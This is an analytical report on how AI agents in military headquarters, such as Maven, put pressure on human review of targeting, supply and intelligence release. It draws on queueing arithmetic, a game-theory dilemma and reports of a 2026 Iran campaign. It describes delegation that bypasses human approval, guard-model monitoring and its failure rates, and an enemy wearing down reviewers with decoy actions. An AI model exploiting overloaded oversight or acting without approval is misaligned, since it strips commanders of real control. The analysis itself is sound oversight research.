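Their choice will depend partly on what their superiors measure. The Department of War memo of January 2026 ordered monthly reports on cycle time and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memo lists barriers such as data sharing, testing and contracting, so the board isn't obviously a threat to target approvals. But if a review step exists only in a headquarters' own procedures, the commander may be able to shorten it without asking any board.

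### When the queue grows

Volume can create pressure even if nobody is trying to shorten the cycle. The load on a group of reviewers is

load = items arriving per minute × minutes of review per item ÷ reviewers on duty.

At a load of 0.5, reviewers are busy half the time. Above 1, work arrives faster than they can finish it, and the backlog grows for as long as that continues. A backlog can also form below 1, because reviewers can't use idle time in a quiet hour to do work that hasn't arrived yet. When the load is low, they clear a rush during the next lull, but as it nears 1 the lulls become too short, and the next rush arrives before they have finished the last.

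The table shows the effect for ten reviewers who are always on duty and take ten minutes per item on average. The figures come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals, widely varying review times and a single shared queue.

| Items per day | Load | Average wait before review begins |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 0.50 | 4 seconds |
| 1,152 | 0.80 | 2 minutes |
| 1,296 | 0.90 | 7 minutes |
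| 1,368 | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| 1,426 | 0.99 | 96 minutes |
| 1,500 | 1.04 | Keeps growing |

When the number of items rises from 1,296 to 1,426, the work grows by a tenth but the wait grows about fourteenfold. A wait that long can make an item urgent that wasn't urgent when it arrived. If a missile launcher will stay in place for two hours, there is plenty of time for a ten-minute review, but only 24 minutes remain if the package has already spent 96 minutes in a queue.

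Reviewers can also shorten the wait quietly by spending less time on each item. If each review takes nine minutes instead of ten, the load at 1,426 items falls from 0.99 to 0.89, and the average wait falls from 96 minutes to between five and six. This doesn't require abolishing anything, and nobody would notice one missing minute in a single review. Reviewers can cut the time again when the queue next grows.

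Ten reviewers working around the clock have 14,400 minutes a day between them, which allows at most 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 items, or 2.9 minutes for each of 5,000. That leaves no spare time for when many items arrive at once.

An increase of that size is realistic. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with maps and satellite intelligence. According to the official, computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude to Maven raised it to 5,000. Somebody is supposed to check the results, even though processing a target doesn't mean striking it.

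*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Probasco doesn't say that a single cell would make them all. But if one did, with the roughly twenty people of the Maven exercises, each decision would get about 72 seconds of one person's time, roughly as long as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide.

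Software companies have the same problem because coding agents write changes faster than engineers can read them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that output can grow faster than "the people authorized to accept its consequences". A company can leave the extra changes unmerged until Monday, but a headquarters at war may find it harder to wait, especially if its officers think the enemy won't.

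### When each side expects the other to hurry

The belief that the faster side wins has a long history in military thought. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and argued that the side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage. According to HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, the idea began in air combat, where a pilot who reacts late gets shot down. Officers have since applied it to whole headquarters.

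The strongest argument for speeding up a staff is that a slow one can issue orders for a situation that no longer exists. If two headquarters plan equally well, but one needs 40 minutes to turn new information into an order and the other needs ten, the faster side may change its plan four times before the slower side issues its order. Even an excellent review by the slower side would then be out of date. If the delay comes mainly from human approval, better software can't remove it.

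Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) apply this to staff agents in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* They imagine agents that revise war plans overnight and produce crisis responses within seconds, and they warn that an enemy with such agents would outpace Western decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours. They want humans to oversee the agents. Two of the three are executives at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, and they disclose this.

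An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, goes further. It argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed while a person sits at the "decide" step, and that an adversary might not accept that limit. Its best evidence is an industry tracker's data on how soon software flaws are exploited. According to the tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack using it fell from about a year in 2021 to a month by 2025 and less than a day in 2026. A defender who sends every patch through a slow human review will sometimes be attacked before the patch is installed.

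The rivalry also works through expectations. In the table below, the numbers rank outcomes for one side, and a higher number is better.

| | Rival keeps full review | Rival shortens review |
|---|---|---|
| We keep full review | 4 | 1 |
| We shorten review | 3 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the rival shortens its review, keeping our full review is worth 4 − 3p on average and shortening it is worth 3 − p, so keeping it is better as long as p is below one half. Both sides would do best if both kept full review, but either will shorten its own once it thinks the other probably has, even if it thinks so because of a false rumour.

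Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the idea to analyse a race to build superintelligence, and contrasts it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Staff review would be a prisoner's dilemma if shortening it against a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3. If being slower did little harm, so that the 1 in the table became a 3, keeping full review would be better whatever the rival did. The argument therefore depends on how much a slower staff loses.

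A slower headquarters probably loses little in much staff work. In the example of the two headquarters, the faster one has an advantage only against opportunities that last between ten and 40 minutes, such as a launcher that moves every 25 minutes. It has no advantage against a bridge or a fuel depot, which will still be there next week.

Supplies and flight time can also limit how quickly a strike happens. If an aircraft needs two hours to reach the target, dropping a 30-minute review from the 40-minute staff process cuts the total time by less than a fifth. If the right bomb won't arrive until tomorrow, dropping the review makes no difference. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Army's faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too. They also note that an air headquarters keeps only a few aircraft on alert for unplanned targets.

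Other critics think the emphasis on speed distracts from judgement. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) objects that viewing AI through Boyd's loop hides its limitations. Air Force Times (2026) reports the view that leaders will still need to decide well when communications fail and information is incomplete, which are poor conditions for an agent that depends on data links. Steckler observes that AI made American strikes on Iran faster and more numerous without bringing strategic success, and compares this to the bombing of Vietnam. The comparison shows that speed isn't enough to win, but it doesn't show that a slower campaign would have done better.

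Speed can also make a staff easier to surprise. White (2026), of the US Army War College, warns that an enemy could feed false signals to a system that acts on its own predictions, provoking a response the enemy has prepared for. White also recalls the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated traders cut the value of shares by roughly a trillion dollars within minutes. Two automated headquarters could similarly escalate a crisis before either government understood it.

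It is also hard to know what the rival is doing. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in remarks reported by the NZ Herald that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, but that authoritarian regimes might delegate more. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* asserts that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing humans. The Cipher Brief essay says only that adversaries may not accept the human limit, and it names no state that has removed a review step.

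That essay, one of the most forceful cases for machine speed, also says that humans add real value in most planning, intelligence analysis and logistics. Its argument applies to a narrower class of decisions, which leaves out most of what a staff does. But a commander who fears being slower than an opponent may speed up the whole headquarters instead of the few tasks where minutes matter.

### What could a headquarters do instead?

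The simplest alternative to dropping review is to add reviewers. A headquarters would need 50 people on duty instead of ten to give each of 5,000 items the same 14.4 minutes. With twelve-hour shifts and no days off, that means 100 people instead of 20. A staff of 100 would still be less than a twentieth the size of the 2003 targeting cell whose performance Maven's users matched.

The new reviewers would need enough experience to reject a bad package, and experienced officers are scarce. A larger headquarters is also harder to coordinate and easier for the enemy to find. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, an essay based on Jensen's research, makes both points and argues for smaller staffs with agents. Adding reviewers involves no delegation, since a person still approves each item. But the number of reviewers must rise with the agents' output,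 and a commander who bought agents to shrink the staff may object.

A less demanding method is to sort items by consequence. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and sending the rest to a person, including actions that are irreversible, novel or uncertain. If four-fifths of 5,000 items are minor, the reviewers are back to 1,000 items, with 14.4 minutes for each.

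For the other 4,000 items, this is delegation. That may be sensible, but "tiered review" is a misleading name if the bottom tier gets no review. The arrangement also depends on correct sorting. If the software wrongly puts 2 percent of the 1,000 serious items in the minor pile, 20 serious items a day take effect without review. Staff actions are hard to sort because their consequences often come later, as with the drone that left the road in the radar example.

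Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested this kind of sorting in a simulation. Turan labelled each of 125 coding-agent actions, such as deleting files or releasing software, as safe, needing approval or forbidden, and deliberately included many hard cases. A guard program, which used a language model for the unclear cases, scored each action for risk and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then became less reliable with each further one.

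With a reviewer who could handle 50 items before tiring, the safest setting sent 72 percent of the actions for review and let through 22 percent of the dangerous ones. Sending every action for review let through 39 percent. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges, and the numbers don't describe real people. But it shows how requiring a human to check everything could make a system less safe.

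Turan also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. Human officers might disagree less, but a headquarters can't sort actions by consequence until someone decides what counts as minor.

Commanders can also approve a whole class of actions in advance. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, proposes letting routine work run without review inside a declared "envelope", partly because people review less well when requests are frequent or hurried. White expects commanders to set the conditions under which an agent acts, including how confident it must be, and would require near-certainty in a tense crisis short of war. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, wants human authority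 to shift with the tempo and the risk of escalation, from approving individual decisions to supervising a machine that takes the initiative.

An agent that acts on advance approval is acting autonomously, much like an Aegis system following rules its crew wrote before a battle. Suppose an officer spends two hours writing a rule that covers 4,000 actions. That averages 1.8 seconds of human thought per action, and the officer does all of that thinking before seeing any of the actions.

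Those two hours may still be more useful than 4,000 hurried glances, if the actions are similar and the rule is narrow. But the rule could stay in force after the situation it was written for has changed, as Patriot's automatic mode did. An expiry date would help, though someone would then have to reconsider the rule. There are plans for advance approval at higher levels too. The Decoder reports that a strategy for putting AI agents on warships and with Marine units would create an "AI War Council" to approve wartime changes to data-sharing and deployment rules before a war begins.

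The most direct way to address the cause of the queue is to reduce the number of items. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, proposes a fixed limit on total review time, such as 100 hours a week. Reviewers take submissions in order of arrival, and those that don't fit within the limit wait. The limit must apply to the time reviewers actually spend. If an institution instead admits work based on estimated review time and insists on finishing it all, reviewers come under pressure again when the estimate is too low. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends that an overloaded system slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers.

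The drawback is that some good proposals will wait or go stale, and a commander may have to explain why the headquarters ignored a target that its own software had found. Working in order of arrival can also leave an urgent item waiting behind a trivial one. An agent could rank the queue, but *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) points out that options the software filters out can disappear before a commander weighs them. The commander would then have delegated the decision to reject those options by omission.

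A minimum delay is a milder way to slow the machine. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the engagement. Five seconds might matter for a weapon, but it would do little for staff work, where ten reviewers have 2.9 minutes per item even at 5,000 items a day. A useful minimum for a target package would be minutes long, and it would help only if somebody spent that time reading the package.

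The remaining option is to have a second model check the first. Suppose the first model makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of 5,000 items a day, and the second catches 80 percent of those mistakes. The number of uncaught mistakes falls from 100 a day to 20, and the check adds little time. The benefit shrinks if the two models tend to make the same errors. The checker also raises false alarms. In Turan's simulation, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly every safe one.

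This is delegation if items that pass can skip human review, because the second model has then become the reviewer. If a person still reviews those items and the second model only flags problems, it is decision support and may make the review better.

The Cipher Brief essay offers a good test for all these arrangements. If a reviewer can't really verify the machine's decision, a headquarters should either slow the system down or narrow its scope until the reviewer can, or admit that the decision is autonomous and design its controls accordingly.

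### Which of the point-defence time conditions carry over?

Two of the six conditions that made automatic point defence acceptable concern time. People could not react fast enough, and waiting was plainly worse than making a mistake. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review also covers saturation, when too many attacks arrive at once.

The reaction-time condition usually isn't met in staff work. It is met in parts of network defence, and nearly met for a few very brief opportunities. But a reviewer with 2.9 minutes for a target package is short of time because of the queue, which the headquarters can change.

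Saturation carries over better, although a headquarters has much more control over some of its load than a ship does, because it can tell its own agents to propose fewer targets. It has less control over incoming intelligence reports and intrusion alerts, and an enemy could add to these on purpose. Turan simulated such an attack by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a guard that sent most of them for review, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time. An enemy with enough decoys might wear down a targeting cell in a similar way.

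Whether waiting is worse than making a mistake depends on the task. Let D be the harm done by delaying for review, q the chance that the review prevents a serious mistake, and H the harm that mistake would do. Skipping the review makes sense only if D is greater than q × H. If a missile is coming over the horizon, D may be the loss of the ship. For a fuel depot that will still be there tomorrow, D is close to zero, and the review is worth keeping even if it prevents a serious mistake in only one of 200 packages.

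But q depends on how much time the reviewer has. A reviewer who gets three minutes instead of fourteen will probably catch less, so in the record the review will look like a step that causes delay and rarely changes anything. A commander who looks only at that record could reasonably conclude that the review is useless, without realizing that it caught little because it was rushed.

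## Which staff functions are most exposed?

Time pressure affects some staff functions in a headquarters more than others. A function is exposed if commanders in a hurry are likely to let an agent carry it out without a person approving each item. Six tests help predict which functions those will be.

1. The function inherits a deadline from fires. A gun crew may be waiting while someone checks whether a helicopter is in the shell's path. Nobody is waiting to shoot while a planner revises next season's campaign.

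2. It handles many similar items. An officer who has approved the same kind of request two hundred times will start to wonder what the approval is for.

3. The next machine can read its output. Air headquarters issue a daily air tasking order, which lists the missions, and an airspace control order, which sets out corridors and restricted areas. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain, both follow a rigid format meant for machines, whereas staffs often write the accompanying special instructions for people. If a person has to read a document before anything can happen, that reading is a check, even if nobody planned it as one.

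4. A mistake seems cheap or reversible. What counts is how the action looks to the commander who grants the permission, who may never see its later consequences.

5. Someone can check the results quickly. This is the best reason to delegate, because mistakes come to light before there are many of them.

6. No rule names a person who must decide. If a rule does, a commander who wants to drop that person has to break the rule, change it or find a generous reading of it.

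The deadline and the volume create the pressure. The other four tests concern how easily a headquarters could give way to it.

In the table, 2 means a function clearly meets the test, 1 means it partly does and 0 means it doesn't. A difference of one point in the totals means little, because the scores are judgements and adding them up treats the tests as equally important, which they probably aren't. Rows with an asterisk are based on general reasoning about the work rather than a published account of the workflow.

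| Function | Deadline | Volume | Machine-readable | Seems cheap | Quick to check | No named person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage of detections | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Supply requests | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Sensor tasking* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Target nomination | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Drafting and sending short orders | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
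| Release of intelligence to allies | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Matching weapons to targets | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Airspace clearance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Damage assessment and restrike | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Civilian-harm estimates* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Legal review* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Campaign planning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Legal review and civilian-harm estimates are under as much time pressure as any function in the table, but they are hard to hand over to a model. A mistake can kill people, nobody can quickly check whether the answer was right, and commanders expect a particular lawyer or officer to stand behind it. A headquarters in a hurry is therefore more likely to rush these people than to remove them, which leads to people approving output they haven't properly checked rather than the model acting on its own. Civilian-harm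 estimates are slightly more exposed than legal review because they produce a number that software can compare with a limit.

Campaign planning is barely exposed, because a headquarters writes few campaign plans and people argue over each one. It gets a single point because a plan has no effect until somebody carries it out.

Matching weapons to targets involves two jobs. The first is choosing a weapon for the effect the commander wants, such as making a building unusable for a while or destroying what is inside it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to do this reliably. The second is allocating aircraft, crews, bombs and tankers across hundreds of missions, which they compare to parcel companies' daily scheduling, although parcel vans don't come under enemy fire.

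The scheduling is easier to automate, but its results are hard to review. At present the target list closes 36 hours before the flying day, and adding one mission after that can mean moving aircraft throughout the plan. Software could work out these changes quickly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say people can do so in the time available only in the simplest cases, so an officer would be approving a schedule that no one could have checked by hand.

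Airspace clearance has a similar problem. Software can compare a shell's path with every known flight route in moments, but it can't account for an aircraft missing from its data, and the shell may bring down a friendly crew. In damage assessment, pilots' mission reports are used to draw up the next target list, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect agents to process those reports faster. If an agent reads "not destroyed" and puts the building back on the list, it has started a restrike, and it may take days to find out whether the pilot was right.

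Short orders are most exposed just after someone has made a decision. Once a user approves a strike, Maven already sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units automatically. Palantir has described a longer automated sequence to the defence publisher Janes, in which, according to Rozouvan in *Special Report*, a person approves the target and the software connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. In one of the company's examples, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to release the missile to confirm the engagement. One approval could then replace several, even though the person who judged the target may know nothing about the airspace or the choice of weapon.

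### Detections and nominations

Nominations start when a computer-vision model labels images and analysts confirm the labels. An executive of Maxar Technologies, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Software already decides which images contain nothing of interest, mainly because there are too many for people to review.

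The analyst's confirmation is the step most likely to be dropped next, probably starting with objects that the model nearly always labels correctly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that these models can be wrong with high confidence, so the natural rule of skipping review when the model's confidence is high enough would let those mistakes through. If 10,000 labels a day skipped review and 98 percent were right, 200 false ones would reach the people who write nominations each day. Those people are used to labels that an analyst has confirmed, and may not realise that this has changed.

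The US Army in Europe has described plans to automate much of this work. At a press briefing on Dynamic Front, a NATO exercise for artillery and missile units, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter said the force must be able to develop, track and pass on at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, or one every 58 seconds (Wright, 2026, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*). Colonel Jeff Pickler called that "beyond the human scope". He said the command was building "agentic processes" to find, develop, strike and assess targets on that scale, and intended many of them to be fully automated by the next year's exercise.

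Pickler's phrase fits the raw sensor data better than it fits the nominations. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to develop each target, 1,500 targets would take 750 hours, or about 63 people each working one twelve-hour shift. That is a lot of analysts, but a large command could find them if it wanted to.

People still check the software's work at several points. Pickler's team wants the software to agree with a room of analysts 90 to 95 percent of the time. Pickler didn't say the checks would end at that level, though reaching it would be an obvious time to propose ending them. At 1,500 targets a day, the software and the analysts would still disagree on 75 to 150. Even when they agree, both may be wrong because they are using the same out-of-date map.

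### Cameras and ammunition

In sensor tasking, each section usually requests coverage of the places it cares about, a collection manager ranks the requests and draws up a schedule, and a duty officer handles changes during the night. The duty officer's approval of unscheduled moves is the step commanders are most likely to drop. A commander might let an agent move any drone that isn't on a high-priority task, as long as the drone stays within a certain distance of its planned route.

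The agent would then send cameras towards things that the detection software can recognise. Each confirmed sighting would count as a success, and nobody would record what happened on the roads the drones had left. After a month the records would show a high hit rate, partly because the drones had flown mostly where the system predicted a sighting. An enemy who noticed this could draw the cameras away with a few cheap decoys. A headquarters could limit the damage by letting people schedule some of the flying hours, but those hours would look inefficient in the same records.

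Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe four steps in supplying ammunition to artillery. Staff forecast what units will need, collect reports of what those units have, write an order, and plan how to move the ammunition. The reports cover needs up to 72 hours ahead and have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Planners reconcile them by voice, email and chat, and keep much of the information in spreadsheets.

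Maven already holds the target lists used to forecast ammunition needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that, with better stock data, it could keep an ammunition order up to date for a commander to review and send. The decision to send is the human step most likely to be dropped, because a wrong delivery seems easy to correct, anyone can count the shells that arrive, and an artillery battery that has run out of ammunition is useless.

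If nobody approved the orders, lorries would set off whenever the forecast changed. This would usually be an improvement, but scarce missiles sent to one unit are unavailable to others, so the software would influence which units could fight. The effect could also reinforce itself. If the supply agent sends missiles to the brigade forecast to fire most, and the weapon-matching software gives priority to units with plenty of missiles, that brigade will fire the most and the forecast will look correct. Convoys also cross other commanders' areas, and somebody has to tell those commanders before the lorries arrive.

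### Maven's disclosure tool

Releasing intelligence to allies scores lower than supply because a rule does require an authorised official, and nobody can take back a secret once it is shared. Yet of all the parts of Maven, the Machine-Assisted Disclosure feature has the published description that comes closest to autonomous execution.

The foreign disclosure officer is central to this work. *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes how these officers handle arms sales, which move more slowly than wartime intelligence sharing. The officer looks for an existing policy or precedent that covers the request. If there is one, and the request is within the limits for that country, the officer approves it under delegated authority. One official estimated that more than 70 percent of cases continue existing sales and are approved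 this way. The others need more review, sometimes by committees drawn from several agencies.

It is less clear what approval remains in Maven, because Palantir's phrase "auto-disseminating releasable products" does not specify who decides that a product is releasable. Pentagon policy narrows the possibilities. Department of Defense Directive 5230.11, which GAO still listed among the governing authorities in 2026, covers all disclosures of classified military information to foreign governments. A Department of Defense manual, in a copy archived in 2012, permits sharing only "when authorized by officials designated under the Directive". A separate directive adds requirements for military intelligence.

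Some official must therefore have authorised the release, but could have done so either by ruling on each report or by setting a standing rule. Such a rule might allow all radar locations in a certain area to be released to three named allies, and the software would then determine whether each report qualified. The published description shows that Maven delivers products automatically, but not that it automatically decides whether they qualify for release.

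Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a tool that would apply the release rules itself. It would take the air tasking order and its accompanying documents and produce a version for each partner nation, leaving out whatever that partner may not see. They consider this job narrow enough for a language model, and officers would still review and approve the products. But reviewing twenty versions of an order, each with different passages missing, is much harder than reviewing one.

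The officer's review of routine items is the step most likely to be dropped. GAO found that the Navy lacked an estimated 126 full-time staff for disclosure and technology release, and that six of ten organisations in a Pentagon survey had missed review deadlines. Officials met urgent requests for Ukraine by working overtime and putting other cases aside. More allies are also joining the same networks. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports that the Pentagon has rapidly extended Maven into environments it shares with allies and partners. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reports that Poland signed a contract for the software in late November.

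The Pentagon has also been moving these decisions to lower levels for years. GAO describes changes that let individual organisations decide cases a committee once had to approve, saving about ten working days each time. The department writes "anticipatory policies", which set out how to review a technology for a group of countries before any of them has asked for it. If officials wrote similar policies for intelligence reports, letting software apply them would be a fairly small step.

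Without the officer, most routine reports would reach allies sooner, and some would save lives. Others would reveal too much. For example, fifty exact radar positions might each be harmless alone, but together they could show a spy in an allied headquarters how well a particular satellite can see. Software that applies a rule to one report at a time would miss this, and no visible failure would reveal the mistake. State Department officials told GAO that speeding up release decisions is potentially dangerous because it is hard to do without sacrificing the integrity of the process. They were discussing arms sales, but the concern seems at least as serious for reports that go out in seconds.

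### Who ranks the functions differently?

Three US Army captains who used AI tools to plan a brigade exercise divide staff work between AI and people according to the kind of thinking it requires. Writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, they recommend using AI aggressively to extract tasks from higher orders, draft documents and put questions to the staff. They say only people should set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk and sign orders. When planning the exercise, the staff also worked out possible courses of action by hand, at a map.

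The captains say these limits follow from the nature of command rather than from any regulatory prohibition. That is weak protection when a commander is in a hurry, as they seem to recognise. They want units to write the limits into their procedures "before operational pressure tests them" and to name a person who validates each class of product. Naming a validator for supply orders or sensor moves would reduce the exposure of those functions, provided the validator had time to do the job.

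Vendors tend to assign more functions to machines. Scale AI's policy paper *Agentic Warfare* proposes three levels of machine authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. It lists planning, logistics, battle management and combining intelligence among the functions that can take more machine support sooner. Lethal, politically sensitive or escalatory functions would need more human judgement and legal assurance.

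The company's list puts planning near the front, while campaign planning is last in the table above. The list reflects how much a language model can help, and the table reflects how much reason a commander has to skip approval. A model can help a great deal with a campaign plan without anyone wanting to skip the commander's approval. A commander has more reason to let ammunition orders go out unread, even though they need a less capable model. The Scale AI paper is about support, though "orchestrate" could easily cover execution as well.

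Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, told Janes that the company's system could adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. Palantir sells to many armed forces, so it has an obvious reason to say this. But if this is true, each customer sets its own limit on how much it delegates to the system.

Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS fellow who studies the war in Ukraine, said in Army Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1500 targets daily* (2026) that "nobody is talking about delegating decision-making to AI" for now, and described the automation as assistance that reduces mental strain. Her statement is consistent with Pickler's plans if "decision" means only the final order to fire, but fits them less easily if it also includes choosing which 1,500 targets reach the officer.

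### How a database can decide what is struck

Some clerical work determines what a force attacks, which is a weakness in the captains' division between clerical work and judgement. One example is keeping the target database current, which involves no weapon and which few commanders would think of as a decision.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how air headquarters have kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. If new information moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. The case for automation here is good, because a shared database that software keeps up to date would prevent many such mistakes. But a wrong entry would reach every command at once.

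Suppose an agent cleans up the database overnight and finds two records for nearly the same place. One describes a barracks, and the other describes a clinic that has since moved into the building. The agent merges them and keeps "barracks" because more reports use that word. In the morning, the no-strike check doesn't flag the building, the civilian-harm estimate is based on soldiers sleeping there, and the lawyer reads a package that describes a barracks. An officer follows every procedure and approves the strike.

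The three reviewers in this example depend on the same record, so they are likely to miss the same mistake. If they worked independently and each missed one bad target in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. People can cause a shared mistake like this without an agent. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that American intelligence maps failed to show that a site in Minab had become a school before a US strike hit it, which officials attributed to human error.

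Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) makes a broader argument about language-model agents in intelligence analysis and battlefield management. According to a summary of the same title by the AI-auditing firm BABL AI, even if a human presses the button, the agent may already have made the main decisions about which target to identify, assess and present. A person couldn't follow an agent through thousands of data streams in real time, so meaningful oversight would need another AI system.

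Generals have always depended on what their staffs chose to show them, but they can ask an analyst why a building is on the list. Ten analysts are also unlikely to share exactly the same blind spot, while ten copies of one agent may well share it. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether the headquarters can trace an entry back to its sources and whether anyone has time to do so.

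Database upkeep would score about 9 on the six tests, close to the top of the table. It involves many similar, machine-readable items, a correction seems trivial, and usually no rule names a person who must approve each change. It loses points because its deadline is loose and a wrong entry may go unnoticed until after a strike.

A headquarters could reduce the risk by letting an agent add sites to the no-strike list without asking, but requiring a named person to approve any change that removes a site's protection. The force would then sometimes spare a target it could lawfully have struck, and an enemy might try to get its barracks listed as clinics.

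## What happened to human review when staff AI was used in fast wars?

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known use of language models in wartime staff work. It began on 28 February 2026, alongside an Israeli campaign. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In a talk reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, about 340 a day.

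Use of Maven rose sharply during the war. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use grew by 89 percent from one month to the next, and unclassified use by 38 percent. Peak daily use of its language models rose about 45-fold, at one point reaching roughly 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that such models read and write.

Agents seem to account for a small part of this. Stanley put "agentic workflows" at 894 million tokens a day, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. That is less than 5 percent of 20 billion, though one may be an average and the other is a peak. The rest was presumably simpler work, such as summarising reports. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense any examples from the war, so outsiders can't tell what the agents did.

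### Did people approve every strike?

Officials say humans did review the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US Central Command, insisted that humans approved them, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle News. Stanley said there is "always" a human analysing the situation and applying context and "legal intent". The Arms Control Association is more guarded and writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone orders a strike.

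No published account of the Iran campaign identifies a target that American forces struck without a person's approval. The closest thing to an exception involves warnings to aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

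A person can't read and approve a report in two seconds. Either someone had approved the reports before the timing began, or software passed them on under a standing rule. The second arrangement would be autonomous execution, step 5 of the five-step scale. Autonomous execution might be sensible here, because a false warning may cause a detour, but a late one may lead to the loss of an aircraft.

Nobody has published how many reviewers Central Command had or how long they spent on each target, so it is unclear how much checking went into each strike approval. The number of targets rose steeply, but no source reports a similar rise in the number of reviewers.

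Staffing fell in at least one area, civilian protection. AP (2026) reported that Pete Hegseth had slashed the size of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a Pentagon office that Congress created in 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, said the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists. According to TribLive, Central Command denied reports that it had only one person working on civilian harm but wouldn't give the real number.

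### Which targets were ready before the war?

The total of 13,000 is a poor measure of time pressure because it mixes targets that staffs prepared in peacetime with targets they found during the fighting. If a staff prepares 1,000 targets over the sixty days before a war, its reviewers see about 17 a day, and no aircraft is waiting for them to finish. But if the staff finds a missile launcher during the war, the launcher may leave while reviewers are still checking the target. Only targets found during the fighting show whether people still review properly under time pressure.

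American officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years. They also added hundreds of locations to the potential target lists in the weeks before the war, according to Washington Post reporting cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Much of the first day's target list must therefore have existed before the war began.

No public count divides the 13,000 into the two kinds. A White House breakdown cited by the Arms Control Association lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. Staffs could have prepared fixed targets such as factories in advance, but crews would have had to find mobile air-defence launchers again during the war. The campaign also created new work, since the system can read damage reports after an attack and draw up new target lists within minutes.

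The distinction may explain two comparisons that otherwise seem inconsistent. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If it was only slightly more than double, American forces were already hitting several hundred targets a day in 2003, without Maven.

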